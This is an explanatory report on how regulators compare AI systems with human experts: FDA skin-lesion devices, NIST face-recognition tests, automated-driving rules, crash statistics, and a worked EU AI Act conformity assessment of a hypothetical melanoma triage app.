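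In the main study, 30 primary care doctors in the US and Australia enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 suspicious lesions. The doctors biopsied every lesion, and two to five pathologists checked each diagnosis. The device caught 95.5% of the 224 high-risk lesions, compared with 83.0% for the doctors, but it cleared only 20.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 54.2%. It therefore caught about 28 more high-risk lesions than the doctors did and raised about 450 more false alarms, or roughly 16 for each extra high-risk lesion caught.

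A lower cut-off explains some of the device's advantage, but probably not all of it. The researchers estimated from the doctors' ratings that the doctors would have cleared only 9.0% of harmless lesions if they had matched the device's sensitivity.

The study's two main criteria were that the device be more sensitive than the doctors and that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. The second is very easy to meet, because a device that flagged every lesion would score exactly 1. A secondary target of 90% sensitivity came from published research on dermatologists, so the study did not test any for comparison.

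Three further studies tested whether the device helped primary care doctors decide which patients to refer, using images of lesions:

| Readers | Lesions | Sensitivity without and with the device | Specificity without and with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | All three common skin cancers and harmless lesions | 82.0% → 91.4% | 44.2% → 32.4% |
| 77 | Mostly pigmented lesions among the harmless ones | 80.5% → 86.3% | 45.7% → 35.1% |
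| 118 | Lesions suggestive of melanoma | 73.7% → 81.8% | 44.2% → 38.6% |

With the device, doctors caught more cancers in every study but also referred more harmless lesions. In the second study, their sensitivity for melanoma rose from 68.8% to 75.4%, so they still missed about a quarter of melanomas. For specificity, the company used a non-inferiority margin of 20 percentage points, which would allow up to 20 extra referrals per 100 harmless lesions.

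The device was also less sensitive to melanoma than to high-risk lesions overall (95.5%), most of which were other skin cancers. It caught 24 of 29 melanomas, or 82.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64.2% to 94.2%. Adding highly abnormal moles, which are not cancers but can be hard to tell from melanoma, raised the figure to 87.5%. Also leaving out patients under 40, for whom the FDA did not authorise the device, raised it to 90.2% (37 of 41), though one more miss would have put it below 90%.

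Leaving out patients for whom the device is not intended makes sense, and doctors would want to refer the abnormal moles too. But a buyer who reads that the device meets a 90% minimum for dangerous lesions might wrongly assume that it catches 90% of melanomas.

The device's negative results were also inconsistent. In a separate study of 64 lesions, repeated scans agreed 84.2% of the time overall, but agreement on negative results was only 46.0%. A patient whose first result was "Monitor" could easily have got "Investigate Further" on a second scan. The FDA judged this acceptable given the clinical results and required the company to include it in the labelling.

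Only 18 of the 1,005 patients had the darkest of six skin types, and only one of those 18 had a melanoma or highly abnormal mole. The company therefore has to run a study with extra darker-skinned patients after release, according to Innolitics. The FDA expects the study to show that the device performs no worse in use than it did before sale.

DermaSensor (2026) claims in its marketing "melanoma sensitivity and accuracy as high as expert dermatologists'" in-person diagnosis. The company may have other evidence, but the main study can't support this claim because the doctors in it worked in primary care. Anyone can check this because the FDA publishes its reasoning and the results for each type of cancer.

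### Planned changes and follow-up

Clearance applies to the version the FDA reviewed. For the dermatologists' devices, the FDA expects that changes to the algorithm, its training data or its cut-off would usually need a new submission. A maker can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes for the FDA to approve in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the FDA's final guidance on these plans.

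The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* that it covers a product's whole life, from design and risk management to the documents makers submit. The FDA published the draft in January 2025, and finishing it is a top priority for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

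When the FDA requires follow-up for the dermatologists' devices, it suggests that the maker enrol the first patient within six months of the FDA approving the study plan, half the patients within two years and all of them within three. Doctors could therefore use a device for years before anyone knows whether it performs as well in practice as it did in testing.

### Clinical evaluation in Europe

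The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no direct counterpart to clearance by substantial equivalence. The maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, collecting and assessing clinical data to show that the device is safe, performs as intended and has benefits that outweigh its risks. The maker decides how much evidence is needed and must justify that decision. For most diagnostic software, a notified body then reviews the evaluation.

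The maker can use clinical data from another device if the two are equivalent in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics. For software, the algorithms must be equivalent, and a small company rarely has access to a competitor's, so the triage company would probably need its own data. Once the device is on sale, the company would have to keep updating the evaluation with data from use.

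In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board published joint guidance on how the regulation fits with the AI Act. The two bodies treat the laws as complementary and let manufacturers combine the paperwork and monitoring. The guidance does not set a sensitivity threshold for any disease, so the triage company would find more specific numbers in the FDA's rules for dermatologists' devices than in either European law. It also predates the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026.

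### Face recognition on hidden photographs

Under the American and European device procedures, the maker usually runs the study, but NIST tests face recognition software itself. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that developers cannot see, such as visa and police photographs. It publishes the results for every developer and repeats the test as new versions arrive.

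The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold *t*. NIST reports two kinds of error:

$$\text{FMR}(t) = P(\text{score} \ge t \mid \text{different people}), \qquad \text{FNMR}(t) = P(\text{score} < t \mid \text{same person})$$

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs of different people that the software wrongly matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs showing the same person that it fails to match. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. NIST compares developers by their FNMR at the same FMR, so a developer can't improve its rank simply by choosing a different threshold.

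A very low false match rate can still produce many errors when police compare one photograph with a large database. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *N* people is:

$$1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of a database of 100,000 people has about a 9.5% chance of producing a false match. If the rate is ten times higher for one group, the chance rises to about 63% for a search of 100,000 people from that group.

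In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST reported differences that large in tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were generally higher for women than for men, and higher for people from East Asia, East Africa and West Africa than for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China did not have higher rates for East Asians, which suggests that training data may have played a part. False non-match rates usually varied much less between groups.

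Lawmakers can use NIST's test results to set a pass mark for products, although NIST itself does not set one or approve products. A 2022 Virginia law allows local police to use facial recognition software only if it achieved at least 98% true positives on a relevant dataset in a NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. Vendors must submit new results every year. The 98% threshold is only useful if NIST measures true positives at a low false match rate.

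The police still have to choose the threshold, the photographs and the database, and decide how to follow up a match. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, after software matched a blurry image from a shop's security camera to his old driving licence photograph. Good results on visa photographs would not have shown how the software would perform on that image, or ensured that the police investigated further before the arrest.

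### Forensic examiners beside algorithms

Police forces often respond to such errors by having a person check each match. In 2018, Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues compared algorithms with several groups of people on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The median AUROC was 0.93 for forensic face examiners, who compare faces professionally, and 0.68 for students. The best algorithm scored 0.96, and one from two years earlier scored 0.68.

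Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's worked better than combining two examiners' ratings. This suggests that the examiner and the algorithm made different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. But accuracy varied widely within each group, and 20 pairs are too few to rank individual examiners. The examiners also had months to complete the test and could use their own tools, unlike an officer checking matches at a busy airport.

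People who check matches may also be far less skilled than forensic examiners. In a 2015 study by David White and colleagues, participants had to decide whether any of the faces suggested by face recognition software showed the person being searched for. They made mistakes on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who did this work were no more accurate than students, while specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. A passport office could not use NIST's figures for the software or a study of specialists to determine how accurate its own staff and software are together.

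### The careful and competent driver

Regulators can also define the human comparator in numbers. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation defines "preventable" by what a competent and careful human driver could do.

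When another car cuts in ahead, the model driver notices once that car has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 m/s².

If the cars are closing at 10 metres per second, the driver uses up 11.5 metres of the gap before braking starts and about 9.5 metres more before the speeds match. To avoid a collision, the driver therefore needs a gap of more than 21 metres at the moment of noticing. An engineer can run this calculation for thousands of combinations of speed and distance and check whether the automated system avoids every collision that the model driver would avoid.

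For a car cutting in, the original regulation also contains a direct requirement. The system must avoid a crash if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed $v$ in metres per second, is more than this many seconds:

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

The first term is the time needed when braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for delay. At 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. This time is measured from when the other car is already about 30 centimetres into the lane, which is later than the starting point used for the model driver, so the two distances aren't directly comparable.

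A national approval authority, or a test organisation it appoints, checks the system on a track and on the road and audits the maker's safety procedures. After approval, the car must record when the system was in control, and the maker must report critical incidents to the authority.

The numbers make the standard easy to apply, but the model driver only reacts to hazards by braking. A careful person might slow down earlier because a driver in the next lane looks lost. The model therefore sets a minimum for emergency reactions but leaves out much of what makes a driver careful.

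The UN's newer rules for automated driving in general cover too many situations for one such model. The UN's vehicle forum had scheduled a vote on them for June 2026. The rules require makers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for the roads and conditions where it will drive. Authorities combine this with audits, tests and monitoring in use.

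The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses the careful and competent driver as a benchmark. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as such drivers, and roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. Companies remain responsible for their vehicles after authorisation, and the authorities can investigate incidents and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act also restricts misleading marketing about what a vehicle can do by itself.

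### Crash rates

Crash rates offer a more direct comparison between automated and human driving, but researchers disagree about how to calculate them. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported on 56.7 million miles its cars had travelled without a human driver. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 85% less frequent than in the researchers' benchmark for human drivers in the same cities.

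The result depends on that benchmark. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, whereas American rules required companies with automated vehicles to report far more of theirs. Researchers can correct for this only by estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Driverless taxis may also use different roads, at different times and in better weather, than human drivers do. Serious crashes are easier to compare because people nearly always report them.

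Deaths are the clearest outcome but also the rarest. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This figure again comes from the rule of three, applied to the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company that changes its software every few weeks would also have to show that miles driven with earlier versions are still valid evidence.

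Average crash rates include crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Suppose the average is ten crashes per million miles, and careful and competent drivers have five. An automated car with eight would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, and a regulator who used only the average would approve it, but it would not meet the UK's aim of at least matching careful and competent drivers.

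Low crash rates can also hide a new kind of mistake. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. A careful human would probably have checked where she was before moving. California suspended the company's permits that month, partly because officials believed Cruise had not disclosed the whole incident.

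### Why chatbots are harder to compare

These precedents are more useful than a typical AI leaderboard because regulators narrowed the question before they compared anyone. They did not meet every condition equally well, though, and a general-purpose chatbot meets fewer of them:

| | Skin-lesion devices | Face recognition | Automated driving | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess a lesion that a doctor finds suspicious | Decide whether two photographs show the same person | Drive on specified roads in specified conditions | Whatever the user asks |
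| Correct outcome | Biopsy result, sometimes disputed | Identity, known from records | No preventable collision | Clear for some tasks, disputed or undefined for others |
| Test data | New patients, but usually in the maker's own study | Photographs that NIST keeps hidden | Authority's own tests, plus the maker's evidence | Often public benchmarks that may be in the training data |
| After release | Incident reports and, if required, a follow-up study | Repeat tests of new versions, but no routine check of use | Recorders and incident reports | Use too varied for one study to cover |

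The lack of a fixed task causes most of the other difficulties. A tester can't sample fairly from everything users might ask, so a comparison with experts covers only the questions somebody chose. The appropriate expert also changes with the question. A chatbot might be compared with a pharmacist on one question and a tax adviser on another, and averaging the two results wouldn't help a patient decide whether to trust its advice about a rash.

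The user also matters more. A doctor can place DermaSensor's probe on a lesion after some training, but members of the public in the chatbot study described earlier often left out important symptoms. Authorities have been reluctant to accept medical software without a trained user, even for narrower tasks. As of March 2026, the FDA had not authorised any phone or web app that gives the public diagnostic information about skin lesions. In radiology, the rule in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* leaves diagnosis and treatment decisions to the clinician.

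The FDA has started to consider how to regulate devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper and warned that these devices may bring risks that earlier AI devices did not (FDA, 2026). The paper ranks risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments and that their advice differed widely. The agency plans to draft guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor).

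A company can restore some of the missing conditions by limiting what its product does. If the triage company uses a language model only to turn a doctor's notes into a referral letter, it can list the facts every letter must contain, have doctors grade letters the model writes from new notes, and compare the errors with those in letters doctors wrote themselves. It can also repeat the test before switching to another version of the model. An assessor could then use the comparison to judge the model's referral letters, but not its answers to a patient who asks whether a mole looks dangerous.

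## What can a conformity assessment conclude from these comparisons?

A European assessor has no figure like the FDA's 90% to check the triage company's file against. Harmonised standards may eventually give more guidance, but those on accuracy and robustness are unfinished. For now, the assessor has to decide claim by claim what the company's comparisons support.

### Where the standards stand

The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first, the quality management standard EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October through its publication in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence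 standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that an earlier draft failed because too few national members approved it, and that reviewers sent 1,288 comments.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard is not specific to any sector. The standard covers a company's procedures and not its test results, so a company could follow it fully and still sell software that misses a third of melanomas. Following it therefore gives no presumption that the software is accurate.

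Accuracy and robustness used to share one draft, prEN 18229-2, which was almost ready for public comment in February 2026. By July, that number belonged to a draft on transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August as the start date for separate projects on accuracy (prEN 18229-4) and robustness (prEN 18229-5). The Spanish agency's guides are therefore out of date where they refer readers to prEN 18229-2.

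Several other documents may matter to the triage company:

| Document | Subject | Possible use for the company | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | Testing the software on photographs | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring performance in classification and similar tasks | Choosing and calculating metrics | In development, July 2026 |
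| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating language systems | Testing the referral letters | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Draft out for comment, May 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Framework for conformity assessment | Preparing for the assessment | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 26582 | Assessing whether an AI system gives correct results | Preparing evidence of accuracy | Proposal, open to a vote until 29 April 2026 |

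In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by having a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts and by allowing a draft to skip its final vote if the public enquiry went well. Remaining comments would then have to wait for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target. Projects that began in August are unlikely to meet it.

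The delay legally prevents providers of biometric systems from choosing self-assessment until they can apply standards or common specifications for accuracy and robustness.

### Working without a standard

The most detailed public interim advice comes from Spain's AI agency and isn't binding. It is based on a trial scheme in which twelve high-risk AI systems from six sectors, including healthcare products, went through simulated conformity assessments (AESIA, 2025).

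According to AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline*, a provider that assesses itself should gather its technical documentation, check that the documentation covers every requirement, and then test by suitable means whether the system meets each one. Reading the documentation may be enough for some requirements, but others need trials of the system. The provider should also record how it carried out each check.

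For robustness, AESIA recommends six steps:

1. Set the requirements and the metrics.
2. Plan the experiments.
3. Run them and record the data and results.
4. Analyse the results against the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret them across all experiments and over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough, and if not, return to the step that needs correcting.

An assessor should look closely at the last step, in which the provider may change the metrics, the experiments or the data collection and repeat the process until the system reaches its goal. Some of these changes will be real improvements, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The provider should therefore use new photographs for each round and keep the results of failed rounds. In one of AESIA's examples, a provider of software for employee promotions stores every experiment with the version of the model it tested,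 which would let an assessor count the attempts.

AESIA also separates verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. If the triage company specified a sensitivity of 85% and its software reached 92%, the software would pass verification. But the assessor would still have to ask whether 85% was a sensible requirement for patients with melanoma.

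### What each claim needs

A company can use a single test score to support claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This version got this score on these cases | The frozen version, the cases, the answer key, and a re-run with the same result |
| It is no worse than defined experts on cases like these | A suitable sample of cases and experts, the same task for both sides, and a margin fixed in advance |
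| It is level with named alternatives | The same cases and fair settings for every product, a margin for what counts as level, and a record of the versions tried |
| It will perform this well in the stated setting | Tests with the patients, cameras and users found there, results for each relevant group, and checks after sale |
| Its performance is acceptable for the people affected | The harm each error causes, the results of current practice, and a pass mark with reasons that don't depend on the product's score |

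Suppose the software caught 276 of 300 melanomas, or 92%, in photographs from four hospitals. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on similar photographs is about 88% to 95%, but that range doesn't apply to general practice, where the doctors, phones and lesions differ.

The company can show that its software works in general practice without claiming that it matches dermatologists or beats rival products. But to show that the product is acceptable, the company must know how it performs in use.

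Even with perfect knowledge of the software's performance, an assessor couldn't calculate whether it is accurate enough. A health service with long waits for dermatologists might accept software known to miss eight melanomas in every 100, while one where every patient sees a specialist within a week might not. The assessor can, however, check that the company chose its pass mark before seeing the results, gave medical reasons for it, and consulted patients and doctors.

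### The triage file, line by line

Imagine that the company applies for a certificate for version 2.1 of its software. The stated purpose is to help general practitioners assess any skin lesion on any adult, using any smartphone, and to recommend urgent referral, routine referral or reassurance. An assessor might decide as follows:

| Claim in the file | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 92% of melanomas and clears 80% of harmless lesions | 300 melanomas and 2,700 harmless lesions from patients referred to four hospitals, all photographed after the company froze version 2.1 | Accept for such patients, after a re-run |
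| Performs as well as dermatologists | 20 dermatologists judged the same photographs | Accept a narrower claim |
| Beats competing models | Scored 86% on a public test set, against 85% for the best of five rivals | Reject |
| Works in poor light | 200 melanomas photographed in bright and dim light | Accept with a limit on light |
| Works on dark skin | Caught 9 of 12 melanomas | Ask for more |
| Works equally well as a phone app | All tests ran on the company's server | Ask for more |
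| Can safely reassure patients | No study in general practice | Ask for more, and leave out this use for now |

The company had set a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. The software's sensitivity for melanoma was one point lower than the average dermatologist's, with an interval from −4.5 to +2.5, so it passed on that measure. Its specificity was three points lower, with an interval from −5.4 to −0.6, so it failed on that one. The company may claim that its software is no worse than dermatologists at catching melanomas in photographs of referred lesions, but not that it "performs as well as dermatologists", because the software raised more false alarms and the dermatologists never saw the patients.

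**Competing models.** According to the test logs, the company tried 14 versions on the public set and reported the best. If the versions were equally good and made independent errors, luck alone would put the best score nearly two points above that version's true accuracy, which is more than the claimed one-point lead. The set is also old enough that its photographs could be in the training data. The assessor can reject the claimed lead without rejecting the product, but the company still has to show that the product's accuracy is in line with the state of the art. It could do this by running the frozen version and its rivals on the 3,000 hospital photographs.

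The software caught 186 of the 200 melanomas in bright light and 178 in dim light. It caught 12 only in bright light and four only in dim light. The drop is four percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 7.9, so the true drop could exceed the five points the company had allowed. The company could photograph more melanomas to narrow the interval. It could also make the app reject dark photographs and report how many it rejects in ordinary doctors' surgeries.

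With only 12 melanomas in people with dark skin, the plausible range for the software's sensitivity in this group is about 43% to 95%. If the software caught 92 of 100, the range would narrow to about 85% to 96%, but collecting that many cases could take years. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a notified body may restrict a device to certain groups of patients or require a follow-up study. Excluding people with dark skin would protect them from the software's errors, but would also deny them any benefit from it. The notified body could instead require a follow-up study and, in the meantime, a warning in the instructions that doctors should not rely on a "routine" result for these patients.

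AESIA wants the test environment to match the one in use because a phone may calculate slightly differently from a server. The company can run the 3,000 photographs through the phone app and compare its answers with the server's, which requires no new patients or doctors.

**Reassurance.** If 2% of lesions in general practice are melanomas and the hospital results hold there, the software would miss 16 of the 200 melanomas among 10,000 lesions. It would also clear 7,840 harmless lesions, so about one in 490 cleared lesions would be a melanoma. The file doesn't show how many melanomas general practitioners miss without the software, so an assessor can't tell whether this is better or worse than current practice. The hospital patients had all been referred, so the test provides little evidence about the ordinary warts and moles that doctors would use the software to clear.

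The company could narrow the intended purpose to helping doctors decide how urgently to refer adults whose lesions they already suspect of being melanoma. The same evidence supports this use better, because these patients resemble the ones in the hospital photographs and a missed melanoma would delay an appointment rather than prevent it. The assessor would still need to know how long patients wait for a routine appointment and how well doctors currently sort these referrals. If the wait is six months, missing 8% of melanomas may be unacceptable even for this use.

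The company would also have to change its brochure to match the certificate. A certificate for sorting referrals would do little for patients if salespeople kept presenting the product as a way to avoid referrals.

### What an assessor can check

The assessor doesn't have to take the company's figures on trust. According to AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline*, the Act gives notified bodies four powers that also apply to medical devices:

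- They get full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as their task requires it.
- They can require more evidence or further tests from the provider.
- If the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must carry out adequate tests themselves, as appropriate.
- If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, they can make a reasoned request for access to the model and its parameters.

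An assessor who has the data can check directly for leaked photographs and disputed labels. Re-running the frozen software should reproduce the 276 detected melanomas exactly. If the software detects 271, the company may have tested a different version or prepared the photographs differently.

An assessor rarely needs the model's parameters to check a comparison. The test for ink marks, for example, requires only the software and some altered photographs. However, a notified body that wants to run its own test on new cases might struggle to find enough biopsied melanomas.

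An assessor can't tell from a spreadsheet whether the dermatologists were tired or in a hurry. The company may also have left out a study that went badly. Dated test logs, ethics approvals and payments to doctors can reveal such a study, but a quick test by the company's own engineers is easier to hide.

Good comparison results also can't make up for training data that don't meet the Act's requirements. In that case, the provider has to retrain the system before applying for another assessment. The triage company's system could match every dermatologist in its study and still be refused a certificate because of its training data.

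A notified body is legally independent of the provider, but the provider chooses it and pays its fees. The Act's procedure requires the provider to declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, which prevents it from applying to several at once and taking the most lenient answer. Internal control involves no notified body, so it lacks even this independence. AESIA wants qualified people who know the system to carry out part of the check, and they may well have helped build it. A provider of recruitment software could make its file more convincing by paying an outside laboratory to re-run the tests.

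### Updates after the assessment

The results are for version 2.1, but the company will probably release many more versions. A new version needs a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The company can also alter the intended purpose without changing the software, for example by starting to offer version 2.1 to parents who want to check their children's moles.

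The company might avoid some of these assessments by submitting a plan to retrain the software every six months on new photographs from the same kinds of phone. In the plan, it should name the test set and the lowest acceptable result for each group of patients, and explain what happens if an update fails. If the company only promises to "improve performance", an assessor can't judge the changes beforehand.

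When the software changes, the company can reuse the dermatologists' original answers and only has to run the new version on the same photographs. To limit the overfitting that repeated testing can cause, it should also add new photographs regularly and have dermatologists judge some of them.

Small losses can also build up across updates. Suppose the plan allows each update's sensitivity for melanoma to be up to one percentage point lower than the previous version's. After five updates, sensitivity could fall from 92% to 87% without any update exceeding the limit. Comparing every update with version 2.1 would prevent this.

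Under the Act, the notified body that issued the certificate examines any change that could affect compliance and decides whether the provider needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again.

### Monitoring after the sale

The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance* describes this monitoring as processes and tools that turn system data into indicators of how the system is working. If the software is used only to sort referrals, useful indicators would be the number of melanomas among patients it marked as routine and how long those patients waited for a diagnosis.

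Under AESIA's robustness guide, a provider whose system falls below its documented level should correct it or, if that is impossible, update the documentation and notify the deployers. Taken alone, this would let the company lower the sensitivity stated in its instructions from 92% to 80% and go on selling the product. Disclosing the lower figure wouldn't make it acceptable for patients. The assessor should therefore ask the company to state in advance the sensitivity it expects and the lower sensitivity at which it will stop selling the software for that use.

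Monitoring can also support a broader claim later. In a well-designed study, doctors could record their own decisions before seeing the software's advice, and the company could follow all the patients. This would show how the software compares with general practitioners. The company could then apply again for permission to have the software recommend reassurance.

### Should the standards set thresholds?

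The new accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, won't necessarily specify the score the triage company needs. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will contain sector-neutral terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. A standard that covers face recognition, exam marking and melanoma can hardly set the same minimum for all three. It is more likely to specify how providers should choose their metrics and justify their thresholds.

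Critics of such procedural standards object that providers can choose comparisons that make their products look good. The triage company could compare its software with trainee doctors, allow a shortfall of ten points and use clear hospital photographs. It could plausibly defend these choices by saying that trainees treat patients too, that a wider margin makes the study affordable, and that hospital photographs come with biopsy results. The file would be complete even if the product were worse than the doctors who use it.

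Defenders reply that no fixed threshold fits every use, and that an assessor can challenge a choice once the provider has written down the reasons. CERRE's point that one general criterion is hard to find supports them. Their argument works fairly well for the triage system, because a notified body can reject the comparison with trainees and ask for one with general practitioners. It works badly for recruitment software and most other uses in Annex III, because nobody outside the company has to read the reasons before the system is sold.

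A harmonised standard could make a later challenge harder. The Commission explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If the standard required only a documented justification, a provider with a weak comparator and a well-written file could claim the presumption. An authority would then have to show that the product was inadequate, probably by running its own study.

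Fixed thresholds also have a loophole, because a company can meet them by testing on easy cases. Suppose the software catches 99% of large, obvious melanomas and 81% of small ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its sensitivity is 90%. If only a quarter of the melanomas in general practice are large and obvious, its sensitivity there is 85.5%. The FDA's 90% minimum for devices used by dermatologists is useful partly because it comes with rules for choosing the test lesions.

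A standard for one type of product could include both the threshold and the rules for testing. Tamponi and colleagues' proposal for field-specific standards is a step toward this. For skin-lesion triage, such a standard might require a comparison with general practitioners, a minimum sensitivity for each dangerous cancer, enough patients with dark skin, and follow-up of anyone the software classifies as low risk. The company would then have little freedom to choose a test that favours its product, and its competitors would have to meet the same requirements.

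Such standards would take a lot of work. The Commission made its original request in May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and EN 18286 became applicable almost three and a half years later. Separate standards for dozens of products could take much longer, and a threshold could be out of date by the time it appeared. It therefore makes sense to start where errors are most serious and experts largely agree on the right outcome. Melanoma triage meets both conditions better than ranking job applicants, where employers disagree about what a good result is.

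The shared collection of good practice that Tamponi and colleagues suggest could include tests, which would save small companies money and stop each of them from inventing a test that favours its own system. The collection could publish only the test designs, including how to recruit doctors, which margins assessors had accepted and why, and which mistakes had led to refusals. A third party could hold the photographs to prevent leaks. Simulated assessments like the Spanish ones could supply early examples, if the companies agreed to publish them.

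People also disagree about who should write these rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained that the Commission was not doing enough to make private standards bodies transparent, inclusive and accountable. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, a decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and said that the Commission reviews the content of standards before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. This matters for thresholds because a decision about how many missed melanomas are acceptable affects patients, and engineers usually draft standards without them.

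The drafters could make flattering comparisons much harder without setting any numerical requirement. They could require every provider to date its analysis plan before the test, report all the comparisons it ran, and include one with current practice at the cut-off the product will use. The company could still add a comparison with trainees, but it would have to report the general practitioners' result beside it. Outsiders can't yet tell whether prEN 18229-4 will contain such a rule because, as ETUC's newsletter notes, standards projects are confidential while in progress.
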